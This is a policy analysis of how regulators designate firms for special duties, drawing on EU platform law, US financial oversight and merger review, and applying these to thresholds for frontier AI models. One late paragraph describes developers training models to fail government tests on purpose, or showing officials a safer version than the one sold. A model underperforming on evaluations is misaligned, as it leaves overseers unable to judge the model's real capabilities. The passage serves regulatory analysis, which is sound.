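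A company is a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, runs an important gateway between businesses and customers, and holds an entrenched position or soon will. As with the AI Act's capability test, numbers create a presumption that a company meets these vague conditions:

- The company has had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
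- The service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.
- It has had that many users in each of the last three years.

A company that meets all the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate the company, which then has six months to comply. Under the European Commission's timetable for the first round, designations were due by 6 September 2023 and compliance by 6 March 2024. A platform has no gatekeeper duties until the Commission designates it, whereas an AI developer's duties start when its model passes the compute threshold. But a company gains little by failing to notify, because the Commission can designate it using whatever information is available.

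The Commission can also designate a company that falls below the thresholds, but it has to show that the company meets the three underlying conditions. It aims to finish its investigation within 12 months and considers factors such as how hard it is for users to switch. For example, Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, had about 11 times the required number of business users but slightly too few ordinary ones. The Commission opened an investigation in September 2023 and designated the service nearly eight months later, in April 2024. Designating an AI model under Annex XIII of the AI Act would require a similar judgement, but the model might be out of date after an investigation of that length.

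Companies above the thresholds can argue that they are exceptions to the presumption, and several have succeeded, at least for their secondary products. In September 2023 the Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser without a full investigation. Five months later, after investigating, it also decided not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service.

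The Commission must review each gatekeeper's designation at least every three years and can reconsider it sooner if the facts change. In April 2025 it ended Facebook Marketplace's designation because the service no longer had enough business users. The AI Act lacks this useful protection for models that enter its top category by passing the compute threshold.

### ByteDance's attempt to rebut the presumption

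ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and argued that it should not be designated a gatekeeper. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, gave the company a week to reply, and designated it on 5 September. ByteDance sued in November. In February 2024 the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case.

By then ByteDance no longer disputed the numbers. TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, according to the General Court of the European Union's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), so the Commission had very little left to prove, and ByteDance had to show that the numbers were misleading.

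ByteDance first argued that its EU turnover was low and that its market value came mostly from China. The court answered that turnover and market value are alternative thresholds, so missing one could not by itself rebut the presumption, although low turnover could still count alongside other evidence. ByteDance also argued that many TikTok users have accounts on other social networks, and that TikTok was a challenger whose rivals had copied it with Reels and Shorts. The court gave more weight to TikTok's growth, which had quickly brought it to half the size of Facebook and Instagram despite those copies, according to a press release on the ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024). The court found that the Commission had made some errors, but that they did not affect the result.

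The judgment matters for AI developers because the AI Act's rebuttal clause uses almost the same words. Under both laws, a company that meets the numerical thresholds must present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that, "exceptionally", the presumption doesn't hold. In ByteDance's case, the General Court held that these arguments must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question, and that raising doubts isn't enough. The evidence doesn't have to be numerical, but it must relate directly to the presumption, so ByteDance could not have defended itself by showing that its conduct made markets more efficient.

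ByteDance appealed, and the EU's highest court heard the case in May 2026. According to Courthouse News, the company's lawyers argued that the presumptions were catching fast-growing challengers as well as entrenched giants. The Commission replied that the law was meant to reach fast-growing platforms before they became untouchable. TikTok seems to be both a challenger and a platform on its way to becoming entrenched, and the law covers companies that will foreseeably become entrenched.

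On 15 October the court's adviser, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, recommended rejecting the appeal. His opinion is not binding, but judges follow such opinions in about four out of five cases, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. He would require a company's arguments to be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses", as quoted in Schrepel (2026), *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*. If they are, he thinks the Commission must open an investigation, even though the law says it "may".

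Schrepel, a competition scholar, objects that this reverses ordinary competition law, in which the authority must prove its case and a company can bring new evidence to court. Biondi reads the law as requiring a platform to submit all its rebuttal evidence with its notification. Schrepel accepts that the legislature designed the law this way, and there is a decent reason for it, since ordinary competition cases can take many years.

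The same rule would be much harsher for an AI developer. ByteDance had several years of user data when it notified, but Larkspur would have to notify before training its model, when its best evidence would be forecasts. If a court read the AI Act in the same way, Larkspur could lose its case because it had no test results yet, although the Act does let it respond to a draft decision.

### User numbers that platforms publish themselves

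The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content and other risks on online platforms, uses a single threshold to decide which platforms have extra duties. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Platforms must publish their user figures every six months. If a platform's figure reaches the threshold, the Commission designates it a "very large online platform", and the extra duties start four months later. These include assessing risks to society, paying for an independent audit, and giving researchers access to data.

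Designation is quick when the company cooperates. On 17 February 2023 Amazon reported more than 45 million users for its European store, according to the General Court of the European Union's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025). The Commission sent Amazon its preliminary findings five days later. Amazon did not dispute that it met the test, and the Commission designated the store on 25 April, 67 days after Amazon published the figure.

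A company near the threshold has an incentive to count conservatively. The messaging service Telegram reported 41 million EU users in February 2024, and later that year it said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million. The Commission can ask for more information or use other sources instead of accepting such a figure, but an outsider can't easily count the users of a messaging app.

The Digital Services Act has no procedure for arguing that a platform above the threshold is harmless. To avoid designation, a company therefore has to dispute the user count or challenge the law itself. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, disputed the count. It sells its own stock and hosts other sellers, and only the hosting makes it an online platform. The Commission counted all of the site's 83 million users, while Zalando estimated from sales that about 30 million were users of the third-party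 marketplace.

Zalando lost because it could not separate visitors who had seen other sellers' information from those who had not. When Zalando and an outside seller offered the same product, both used one page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size or similar detail. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025) explains that the Commission could therefore treat every visitor as having seen the other sellers' information. A company that can't produce the decisive figure bears the consequences, as Tansy would under the AI Act if it could not find out how much compute had gone into the model it was adapting.

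Amazon challenged the law, arguing that shops did not create the risks in question and that the duties violated its rights, including its freedom to conduct a business. The court agreed that the duties interfered with that freedom but found the interference justified. According to *DSA* (2025) from the Court of Justice of the European Union, it reasoned that a marketplace with over 45 million users could expose very many people to illegal content, so the threshold was not arbitrary. The legislature also had broad discretion, which suggests that an AI developer would have trouble persuading an EU court that 10^25 operations is the wrong threshold. SpaceDaily's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025) reported that Amazon said it intended to appeal.

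Even the losing companies had to wait a long time for an answer.

| Company | Designated | General Court ruling | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 5 September 2023 | 17 July 2024 | 10 months |
| Zalando | 25 April 2023 | 3 September 2025 | 28 months |
| Amazon | 25 April 2023 | 19 November 2025 | 31 months |
| Apple | 5 September 2023 | 8 July 2026 | 34 months |

ByteDance got its ruling sooner because the court agreed to expedite its case. Apple had argued that its App Stores for different devices were separate services, which would have divided its users among them. The court treated them as one service because they all connect app developers with users, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026).

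The duties generally applied while the cases were pending. Amazon won a temporary exception in September 2023, when a judge suspended its duty to publish a database of its advertisements, but a higher court reversed that order six months later.

### Insurers and the Financial Stability Oversight Council

In 2008 the US government rescued AIG, an insurance group that had sold huge amounts of protection against losses on mortgage debt. The federal agency that supervised the whole group, the Office of Thrift Supervision, later admitted that it had underestimated the risk. Congress responded in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council, chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The council can designate financial companies other than banks, which the Federal Reserve then supervises under stricter rules.

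Section 113 of the Act has no automatic threshold. The Council may designate a company if its financial distress, or the nature of its business, "could pose a threat" to the country's financial stability. Two-thirds of the ten voting members, including the Treasury Secretary, must agree. The company gets a written explanation of the proposed designation and can ask for a hearing. If designated, it has 30 days to sue, and a judge decides whether the designation was arbitrary and capricious, the usual American test for an unreasonable agency decision.

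The Council added its own public filter in 2012. It would look more closely at a company that had at least $50 billion in assets and met one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion in debt. This was much like the two-stage approach that Heim and Koessler recommend for AI. A company could calculate whether it met the thresholds in the first stage, but not what the Council would decide in the second.

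The Council used the power on four companies. It designated AIG and GE Capital, the lending business of General Electric, in July 2013, and the insurer Prudential that September. The review of MetLife, then the largest American life insurer, took longer. Its final stage began in July 2013 and lasted about 17 months. The Council proposed a designation in September 2014 and made it final on 18 December 2014.

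### Why MetLife won

MetLife sued in January 2015, and on 30 March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer, in the federal district court in Washington, struck down the designation.

Her first reason was that the Council had departed from its own guidance. In 2012 the Council had promised to consider how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, using factors such as its debts and existing regulation. In MetLife's case it assumed that the company was already in distress and asked only what would happen next. An agency may change its policy, but it has to acknowledge and explain the change, and the Council denied that it had made one.

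She also found that the Council had not shown how MetLife's distress would damage the economy. It had listed the banks and investors with money at stake without estimating how much they would lose or whether the losses would destabilise them. Finally, it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the EPA had acted unreasonably by ignoring costs when it decided whether to regulate power plants.

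The ruling sets a demanding standard for a regulator that is trying to prevent rare disasters. Very few people would have predicted AIG's failure two years before it happened, and a council that had to show failure was likely might never act in time. But Collyer's first objection was narrower, because the Council could have met it by explaining why it left vulnerability out. Her second is harder to answer, because officials who believe that a company's failure would spread through the economy ought to be able to describe roughly how.

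A court using the same standard could ask similar questions about an AI designation, such as how a high score on a hacking test would lead to actual damage. The answer might depend on guesses about attackers and defences. The MetLife case also gives officials an unfortunate reason to publish as little as possible. The judge could hold the Council to its guidance because the guidance was public, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are following unpublished guidance.

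The appeals court never ruled on Collyer's decision, because the Trump administration agreed to drop the appeal in January 2018. By then the Council had released two of the other companies. It released GE Capital in June 2016, after the company sold much of its business and cut its assets by more than half, and AIG, which had also become smaller, in September 2017. Prudential was the last company released, in October 2018. It had more assets than when the Council designated it, and the Council released it mainly because it had changed its assessment of the danger.

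The Council doesn't appear to have designated another such company since. In December 2019 it adopted guidance that required it to weigh costs and consider how likely a company was to fall into distress before designating it. In November 2023, under a different administration, it withdrew those requirements. The Federal Reserve never finished writing the special capital rules for designated insurers. A power that depends so much on judgement evidently gets used only when officials want to use it, and those officials may leave office before they finish the work.

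### Mergers: notice and a waiting period

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department before a large merger. Congress had seen how hard it was to separate companies once they had merged. El Paso Natural Gas bought a rival pipeline company in 1957, and the Supreme Court ruled against the merger in 1964. El Paso did not give up the business until 1974.

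Whether companies must file depends mainly on the value of the deal. The statute set the threshold at $50 million, and the Federal Trade Commission adjusts it every year. In 2025 it was $126.4 million. Smaller deals above the threshold are covered only if the companies also meet a size test, and the rules contain many exemptions. Lawyers can usually settle whether a deal is covered before anyone files.

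After filing, the companies have to wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash offer to shareholders. If the agencies do nothing in that time, the companies can complete the deal. The agencies can also issue a "second request" for documents, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies have supplied them. Investigations at this stage often take most of a year. The agencies don't have to prove anything to issue a second request, but to stop a merger they normally have to persuade a federal judge that it may substantially lessen competition.

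Suppose a larger company agrees to buy Larkspur and both file on 1 March 2027. If the agencies stay silent, the wait ends on 31 March and the sale can go ahead the next day. If the agencies issue a second request and the companies finish answering on 1 September, the wait lasts until 1 October. The agencies would then have to sue if they still objected.

Merger review is the intermediate system between notice and licensing described at the start. The companies have to wait before merging, but they don't need approval. Once they have answered the agencies' requests for information, they can go ahead if the agencies don't act in time. The agencies can still sue after the merger is complete.

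The default also keeps the workload manageable. In the 2022 fiscal year, companies reported 3,152 deals and the agencies issued second requests for only 47, about 1.5 percent, according to their annual report. The agencies can let nearly every deal through because most mergers are harmless. An AI regulator might get far fewer notices but need to scrutinize a much larger share of them.

A company that fails to file, or takes control before the waiting period ends, faces a penalty for each day of the violation. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 a day, or about $19.4 million a year, compared with $365,000 for a developer that stays off New York's AI register for a year. Settlements are usually below the maximum. ValueAct, an investment fund, paid $11 million in 2016 to settle claims that it had bought shares in two oil-service companies without filing, while planning to influence their merger.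 In January 2025 three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million because the buyers had taken over part of the seller's business during the waiting period.

### Where AI models differ

The most obvious difference is speed. The Digital Markets Act normally waits for three years of user numbers before it presumes a company's position is entrenched. If a review of Larkspur's model began on its release date, 1 September 2027, and took 17 months, as the Council's review of MetLife did, it would end in February 2029, probably after Larkspur had replaced the model. Even the EU's 45 working days would be a long time to leave a dangerous model uncovered. Automatic coverage under the AI Act avoids part of this problem.

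The merger timetable fits AI better because the companies wait while officials work. But merger lawyers can spend the 30 days reviewing existing documents about companies with a business history, while officials testing a new model may have to discover abilities that its developer doesn't know about. Default clearance would protect Larkspur from indefinite delay, but it would also let the company release a model that officials hadn't understood in time.

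An AI model can also be easier to hide than the businesses and deals that the older rules cover. An insurer publishes accounts and already answers to state regulators. A popular online shop or social network is hard to hide, although it can conceal its exact number of users, and a merger changes who owns a company. A developer can train a model and use it internally without any comparable sign. Regulators using merger-style penalties would therefore need better ways to find the companies that didn't file.

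Merger law offers a good way to handle commercial secrets. Its thresholds and deadlines are public, but the filings are confidential, with exceptions for court proceedings and Congress. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could tell its investors whether and when it had to file without revealing anything about its model.

The older rules also depend on a late decision still doing some good. The Commission can order a platform to change its service, the Federal Reserve can make an insurer hold more capital, and El Paso eventually gave up its pipeline. If Larkspur keeps a model's weights on its own servers, it can switch the model off later, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Once it publishes the weights, other people have copies that no court order can reliably recover, and the agencies' right to sue later would be of very little use. A waiting period before release is therefore more useful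 for open models than for closed ones.

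## Which models each approach catches, and how companies and officials respond

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year but still misses some very capable ones. Triggers based on capability or on a company's spending correct some of these errors and introduce others. Officials can't apply any trigger to a model until they know it exists, and they usually depend on its developer to tell them.

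### Counting the models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, lists 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train. The list ends around mid-2025, so the number must be higher now. Only two entries, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and the Claude estimate is speculative. The 33 models come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of them.

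Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI often has to infer it. It has high-precision estimates for nine of the 33 models, none of them from those three companies. When it lacks training details, it compares a model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. In tests on known models, this method was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 operations, above the EU threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. Another 22 models are probably below the threshold, but Epoch AI can't rule out that they exceed it.

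In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how these numbers will grow. They project how much computing power the world will use for AI, assign 30 to 40 percent of it to training models for release, and divide that share among models of different sizes in roughly the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

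| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10^25 | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models above 10^26 | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| All models above 10^27 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| That year's new models within a factor of ten of the largest | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method and projects around 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of about 10 and 80. For 2030 it projects 235, with a range of 61 to 528. The two forecasts agree well for 2027, but both date from spring 2025 and draw on the same database of notable models, so they could share its errors.

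Both forecasts count a different set of models from the one a law would cover. Kumar and Manning note that their figures include models released only in China, which EU and US rules wouldn't cover, and leave out modified versions, which those rules might cover. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because the company made R1 by refining V3.

Even so, the growth is a problem for regulators. The median forecasts imply about 40 new models above the EU threshold in 2027, roughly one for each person the AI Office has working on enforcement. Kumar and Manning think governments could either reduce duties on less risky models while hiring more staff, or narrow the rules to cover fewer models.

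A threshold that moves with the frontier could limit the number of models covered. If a rule covered only models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far, Kumar and Manning expect it would cover about 15 new models a year through 2028. Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, so the threshold after it would have been 4.6 × 10^25, and Larkspur's planned model, at 3.6 × 10^25, would not have been covered.

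A moving threshold makes planning harder, though. Larkspur would need to know the size of the largest training run, which a rival may be keeping secret, and the threshold could move again before Larkspur finished training. Officials would have to publish the threshold regularly, and they couldn't calculate it without reports from the leading developers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) argues that the unpredictability is an advantage, because developers would find it harder to time their releases around the threshold. The argument is based on an analogy with bank regulation and uses no data from AI companies.

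Fixed thresholds at least let companies know whether their models are covered. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on the draft of California's expert report, accepts that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete and need updating. It adds that other policy areas have the same problem and governments regulate them anyway.

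### Capable models below the line

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a far smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Within months another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both. Epoch AI thinks these small models probably took less than 10^25 operations to train. If so, even the EU's presumption would not cover them.

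Much of what these models can do comes from inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it. A dense model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so a 70-billion-parameter model uses about 1.4 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer. If it makes 100 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it uses a thousand times as much computation and is more likely to find a good answer, but its training compute stays the same. Repeated attempts help most when a correct answer is easy to recognise, as in hacking, where an attack can be tried on a test machine to see whether it works.

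Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the EU AI Act and Biden's order both set thresholds for training compute without mentioning inference. As an illustration, he suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that makes many attempts. The reduction surely varies by task. He still thinks training compute is useful for a first screen, and Heim and Koessler would also use it that way.

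Better training methods further weaken the link between compute and capability. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. If they are right, a threshold set between the amounts of compute used to train these models would cover the less efficient developer and miss similarly capable competitors.

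Lawmakers could partly close the gap that distillation creates by changing what developers count. Larkspur's small model, described earlier, took 7.1 × 10^24 operations under the EU's method. If Larkspur also had to count the larger model that wrote some of its training data, the total would be 4.3 × 10^25. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting such teacher models. It also argues that developers could keep substantial parts of the process out of the total if they left out recomputed work and discarded branches. But a developer can only count a teacher's compute if it knows the figure, and Larkspur would have to guess if it had trained on text from a rival's chatbot.

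No accounting rule solves the problem of systems built from several models. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a system running hundreds of small models in parallel is less dangerous than one large model just because each small one took less compute to train. They also imagine a developer with a very skilled autonomous agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Either might be fairly safe alone, but the agent could get that knowledge by querying the weaker model.

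### What a capability test misses

Testing what a model can do avoids most of these problems, because it doesn't matter how the model acquired the skill. But the test has to cover the right skill and the right system. The NSA's benchmark tests hacking, so it would miss the biologically informed pair. It would also underestimate the small model that makes 100 attempts if the testers allowed it only one.

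A broader test could use the broader definition of the frontier in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers general-purpose models and systems at most a year behind the best ones across a wide range of benchmarks. Because the definition includes systems, it could cover a product that combines small models. But a regulator would have to choose the benchmarks, test many products and decide which ones were within a year of the best. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that laws more often use compute, revenue or spending as proxies, though it cites pre-training compute as a good example of how a proxy can fail.

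Designation based on capabilities can also come too late. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that people often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even deployed it, and by then someone may have stolen it. The paper prefers to base oversight on compute for this reason, and because only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs in 2025, each once or twice a year. The number of companies still looks roughly right, but they now train frontier models considerably more often.

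Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it. A government that runs its own tests partly avoids this problem, but it still needs to know what to test for, and the developer's own researchers are often the first to notice something odd.

### Covering the company

Because of these problems, Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on the company, such as their sample threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. The law would cover a developer above the threshold whether it built one huge model or hundreds of small ones, and could address risks that don't come from any particular model. For example, a foreign government might steal a valuable training method that the company guarded poorly, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems.

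A company trigger also removes the need to decide what counts as a new model. Developers constantly refine, combine and adapt existing models, and under a model-based rule, lawyers have to decide which changes require a new report. Under the alternative Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, a covered developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found, plus any major decision likely to increase capability or risk in the meantime.

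The obvious way to avoid such a law is to divide a company's spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could deal with this, since banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control. They also expect attempts to be easy to notice because so few companies are at the frontier. That seems right for wholly owned subsidiaries, but looser arrangements would be harder to judge. If a cloud company pays for a start-up's chips in return for shares, officials might disagree about which company is spending the money.

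Ball and Ramakrishnan are more concerned that a company trigger could miss too much. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a rule for the biggest spenders won't cover the companies building them. They argue that the biggest developers would still present distinctive risks and need their own rules, but admit that they have no very good answer for the other companies.

The objection applies to Larkspur even without any such spread. It has spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years, or about $400 million a year, so the sample threshold wouldn't cover it even after it trained its model using 2 × 10^26 operations, though California's compute test would. A lower spending threshold could cover more companies, but it would include some that spend heavily on many modest models.

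a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, prefers revenue to either compute or training cost. It argues that small and large companies alike are trying to build successful models, so tests based on development don't separate them well, while revenue shows which companies can bear a heavier burden. This is a good argument about who can afford to comply and a poor one about who is dangerous. A developer with no customers at all could have one of the most capable models in the world. The firm also has a financial interest in keeping start-ups outside the rules.

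A hybrid would avoid some of these gaps. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest a law could cover any developer that had trained at least one model with 10^26 operations, and then apply to everything risky the company does. Once Larkspur had trained its larger model, its small distilled one would come under the law too. The hybrid would still miss a company that had built only small, efficient models.

### Open-weight and foreign models

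Arab48 explains that releasing a model under an open licence in the EU doesn't exempt its developer from the systemic-risk duties. The EU excuses open-source developers from some documentation, but only if their models are outside the systemic-risk category. The Commission has also written to Chinese companies, so it does not treat being based abroad as an excuse.

Regulators may still have nobody to enforce the law against. Suppose Larkspur publishes a model's weights and then goes bankrupt. Thousands of people have copies, but the company that had the legal duties no longer exists. Someone else could remove the safeguards using far less than a third of the compute used to train the original model, so the EU's rule on modifications wouldn't make that person a provider. Even a much stricter rule would be hard to enforce if the person were anonymous.

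A government's power over a foreign developer depends mostly on the revenue and assets the developer has in its jurisdiction. The European Commission can fine a Chinese company that has offices and paying customers in Europe, and can order it to withdraw a product. A company that only posts model weights on a public website may have no European revenue or assets. Four of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list come from Chinese developers, and more Chinese models are among the 22 uncertain ones.

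Open weights make testing easier, because the NSA can download the model and run its classified test without the developer's cooperation. But designating the model afterward would do very little, since early access is pointless once the weights are public.

Officials can still put pressure on the companies that host a published model. Ansari finds that modifying a model can remove the controls inside it, while controls on the platform around it can persist. Pressure on hosts works for large models that need rented data-centre chips. But a 70-billion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter takes up only about 35 gigabytes, so people can run it on a good workstation, without a host to enforce controls. Ansari also does not rate any of his 20 proposed mechanisms as adequate against a government that runs models itself.

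### Why designation needs notice

Officials can designate a closed model by its capabilities before release only if they know it exists and can test it. In the EU, they learn about most models through the notice duty, and the Commission can then demand access. However, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes this power as one for cases where "technical compliance dialogues" with developers aren't sufficient, and those dialogues depend on companies taking part.

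The US order provides for testing models but doesn't require developers to notify the government about them. If Larkspur starts training in June 2027 and releases its model on 1 September without telling the government, the NSA might finish testing it on 1 October, a month after release. If notice had been required, officials could have known about the model in spring and asked Larkspur for a copy in August, though the company might have refused.

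Notification, in turn, depends on detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the regimes it reviewed, including the AI Act and Biden's order, rely on developers to report their own compute figures. None has an independent technical way to check that the figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every relevant training run. A developer could also split a run across several places so that each part looks too small to report.

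Epoch AI's search shows roughly what a regulator could do from outside. It covered new releases from companies with enough chips, high scores on public leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models. A search like this will find almost any successful product, but not a model that a company uses only internally.

Outside estimates of compute are also too imprecise to settle a dispute. Epoch AI's error range extends to a factor of five. An error that large could put Larkspur's model of 3.6 × 10^25 operations at 7 × 10^24, below the EU threshold, or at 1.8 × 10^26, above California's. Epoch AI also doesn't use benchmark scores to estimate the compute of reasoning models such as o1, because their scores depend partly on inference. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so outside estimates have probably become less reliable.

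An outside estimate is enough for officials to decide whom to question. After that, they need chip records, information from a cloud provider, or an employee willing to talk.

### When a fine is enough

Suppose a law requires developers to give notice and wait 30 days before releasing a covered model. A large company with $40 billion in annual turnover expects the wait to cost it $0.8 billion. The fine for saying nothing is 3 percent of turnover, or $1.2 billion. If the state has a probability p of finding out, then:

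Expected fine = p × $1.2 billion

The fine alone makes silence more expensive than waiting only if this is more than $0.8 billion, so:

p > 0.8 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.67

The state would have to catch the company about two times in three.

| Chance of detection | Expected fine | Average gain from silence |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.30 billion | $0.50 billion |
| 50% | $0.60 billion | $0.20 billion |
| 67% | $0.80 billion | None |
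| 90% | $1.08 billion | Loss of $0.28 billion |

With a 25 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $3.2 billion, or 8 percent of turnover, to deter the company. The EU maximum is 3 percent, or $1.2 billion. If the company expected to pay only half the maximum, $0.6 billion, the fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain.

The calculation is harsher for a small company such as Larkspur. In the extreme case, a 30-day wait could cost it a month's sales, or about €25 million of its €300 million turnover. Its maximum EU fine would be €15 million, so again waiting could cost more than the fine even if detection were certain.

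These figures leave out several things, most of which make failing to notify less attractive. Customers might leave a company that had broken a safety law, and officials could order it to withdraw the model. If being caught cost the company another $0.8 billion in lost business, the chance of detection needed to deter it would fall to 40 percent. Delays also often postpone sales rather than prevent them. If three-quarters of the business lost to the delay came back afterward, the delay would cost only $0.2 billion, and a 17 percent chance of detection would be enough even without that extra loss from being caught.

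But the state might take years to impose a fine, and executives may care more about beating a rival this month than about a penalty their successors will pay.

The largest omission is that notice causes no delay in most of the regimes described so far. An EU developer can notify and continue its work. If notifying meant $50 million of compliance work that the company would otherwise avoid, a detection rate of just over 4 percent would deter it from failing to notify. The voluntary US programme is roughly the opposite, with up to 30 days of government access and no fine for refusing. A lawmaker who adds a compulsory wait to a notice rule therefore also has to improve detection or raise the penalty. Otherwise the companies most worried about delay will have a reason to stop notifying.

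Officials would be unlikely to miss a new flagship model from OpenAI, so the calculation matters most for a developer whose model looks ordinary from outside or whose compute could plausibly fall on either side of the threshold.

### What companies have done so far

The clearest record of companies failing to disclose concerns a different EU duty, the summary of training data that developers must publish. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* gives the count when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. Later that month, the Commission sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Since many companies failed to publish a summary even though anyone can see when one is missing, some developers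 are probably no more careful about confidential notices, which outsiders can't check.

Some of the gaps may have innocent explanations. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. AI Accountability Lab says that if Luna is the base model for Sol, OpenAI may not have needed a second summary, unless the two differ enough to count as separate models. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to avoid this sort of dispute about model boundaries. The case also shows how a company could divide a product line to reduce its duties, though there is no evidence that OpenAI intended this.

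There is much less evidence that developers keep models just under a compute threshold. If many were doing so, there should be a cluster of models slightly below 10^25 and few slightly above. Epoch AI's list has six models between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so developers weren't avoiding that range. But nearly all the listed models came out before August 2025, when the EU's duties began, so their developers had little reason to avoid it. A list of models from 2026 would be a better test, but a typical factor-of-two error in the compute estimates could still hide the pattern.

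Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit unclear rules on counting compute. The prediction is reasonable, given that Telegram gave vague user figures when it was near a regulatory threshold. But it would be hard to prove that a developer built a smaller model to avoid oversight, because developers also have legitimate reasons to build smaller models, such as lower running costs.

Companies could also choose when to notify. The EU's two-week deadline runs from when a developer knows that its model will cross the threshold, so a company could put off estimating whether it will. It might also present a new model as an update to one released before August 2025, since older models have a transition period, according to Arab48. Nobody appears to have documented either tactic.

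The same is true of deliberate underperformance in government tests. A developer could train its model to fail the tests, or give officials a version with stronger safeguards than the one it sells. Officials can reduce the risk by also testing the version on public sale, and the developer would need to explain any large difference between the results. A developer caught doing this would lose the government's trust and probably its contracts, so it seems unwise for any company with much federal business.

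However, a company may want to be covered. De Mooy expects the government to let developers advertise that their models have completed the 30-day security review. Such a claim could mislead customers, because a review of hacking ability is little evidence of whether a model gives safe medical advice or protects personal data. No such advertising has been documented under the US order yet, and the order's secrecy would make any such claim hard to verify.

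### What officials have done so far

Officials have failed to act, or acted late, more often than they have designated too broadly. The EU has apparently still not published its list of models, BIS has not finished its reporting rule, and the American financial council has apparently made no designations since 2014. Some of this is restraint, but companies that have not notified regulators learn from it that staying silent is fairly safe.

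An understaffed office will tend to spend its time on developers that have already notified it, because it knows where they are and has their documents. Honest companies then get most of the scrutiny. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect compute thresholds to also waste officials' effort on audits of how companies count their operations, with no matching gain in safety.

Officials who find time to designate models may cover too many. The public will blame them if they miss a model that later helps someone attack a hospital, but hardly anyone except the developer will notice if they cover a harmless one. This pattern is not visible in AI so far, partly because the US designations are secret. The Pentagon's action against Anthropic shows that officials can apply a broad statute aggressively, but it arose from a contract dispute, not a covered-model test.

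Favouritism is equally hard to observe. Without published criteria for early access, an organisation left off the list can't tell whether officials applied a sensible rule or rewarded their friends. A compute or revenue threshold leaves less room for this, because anyone with the figures can repeat the calculation. Officials could still favour a company by not investigating it, and under a self-classification law, outsiders couldn't tell that company from one the law never covered.
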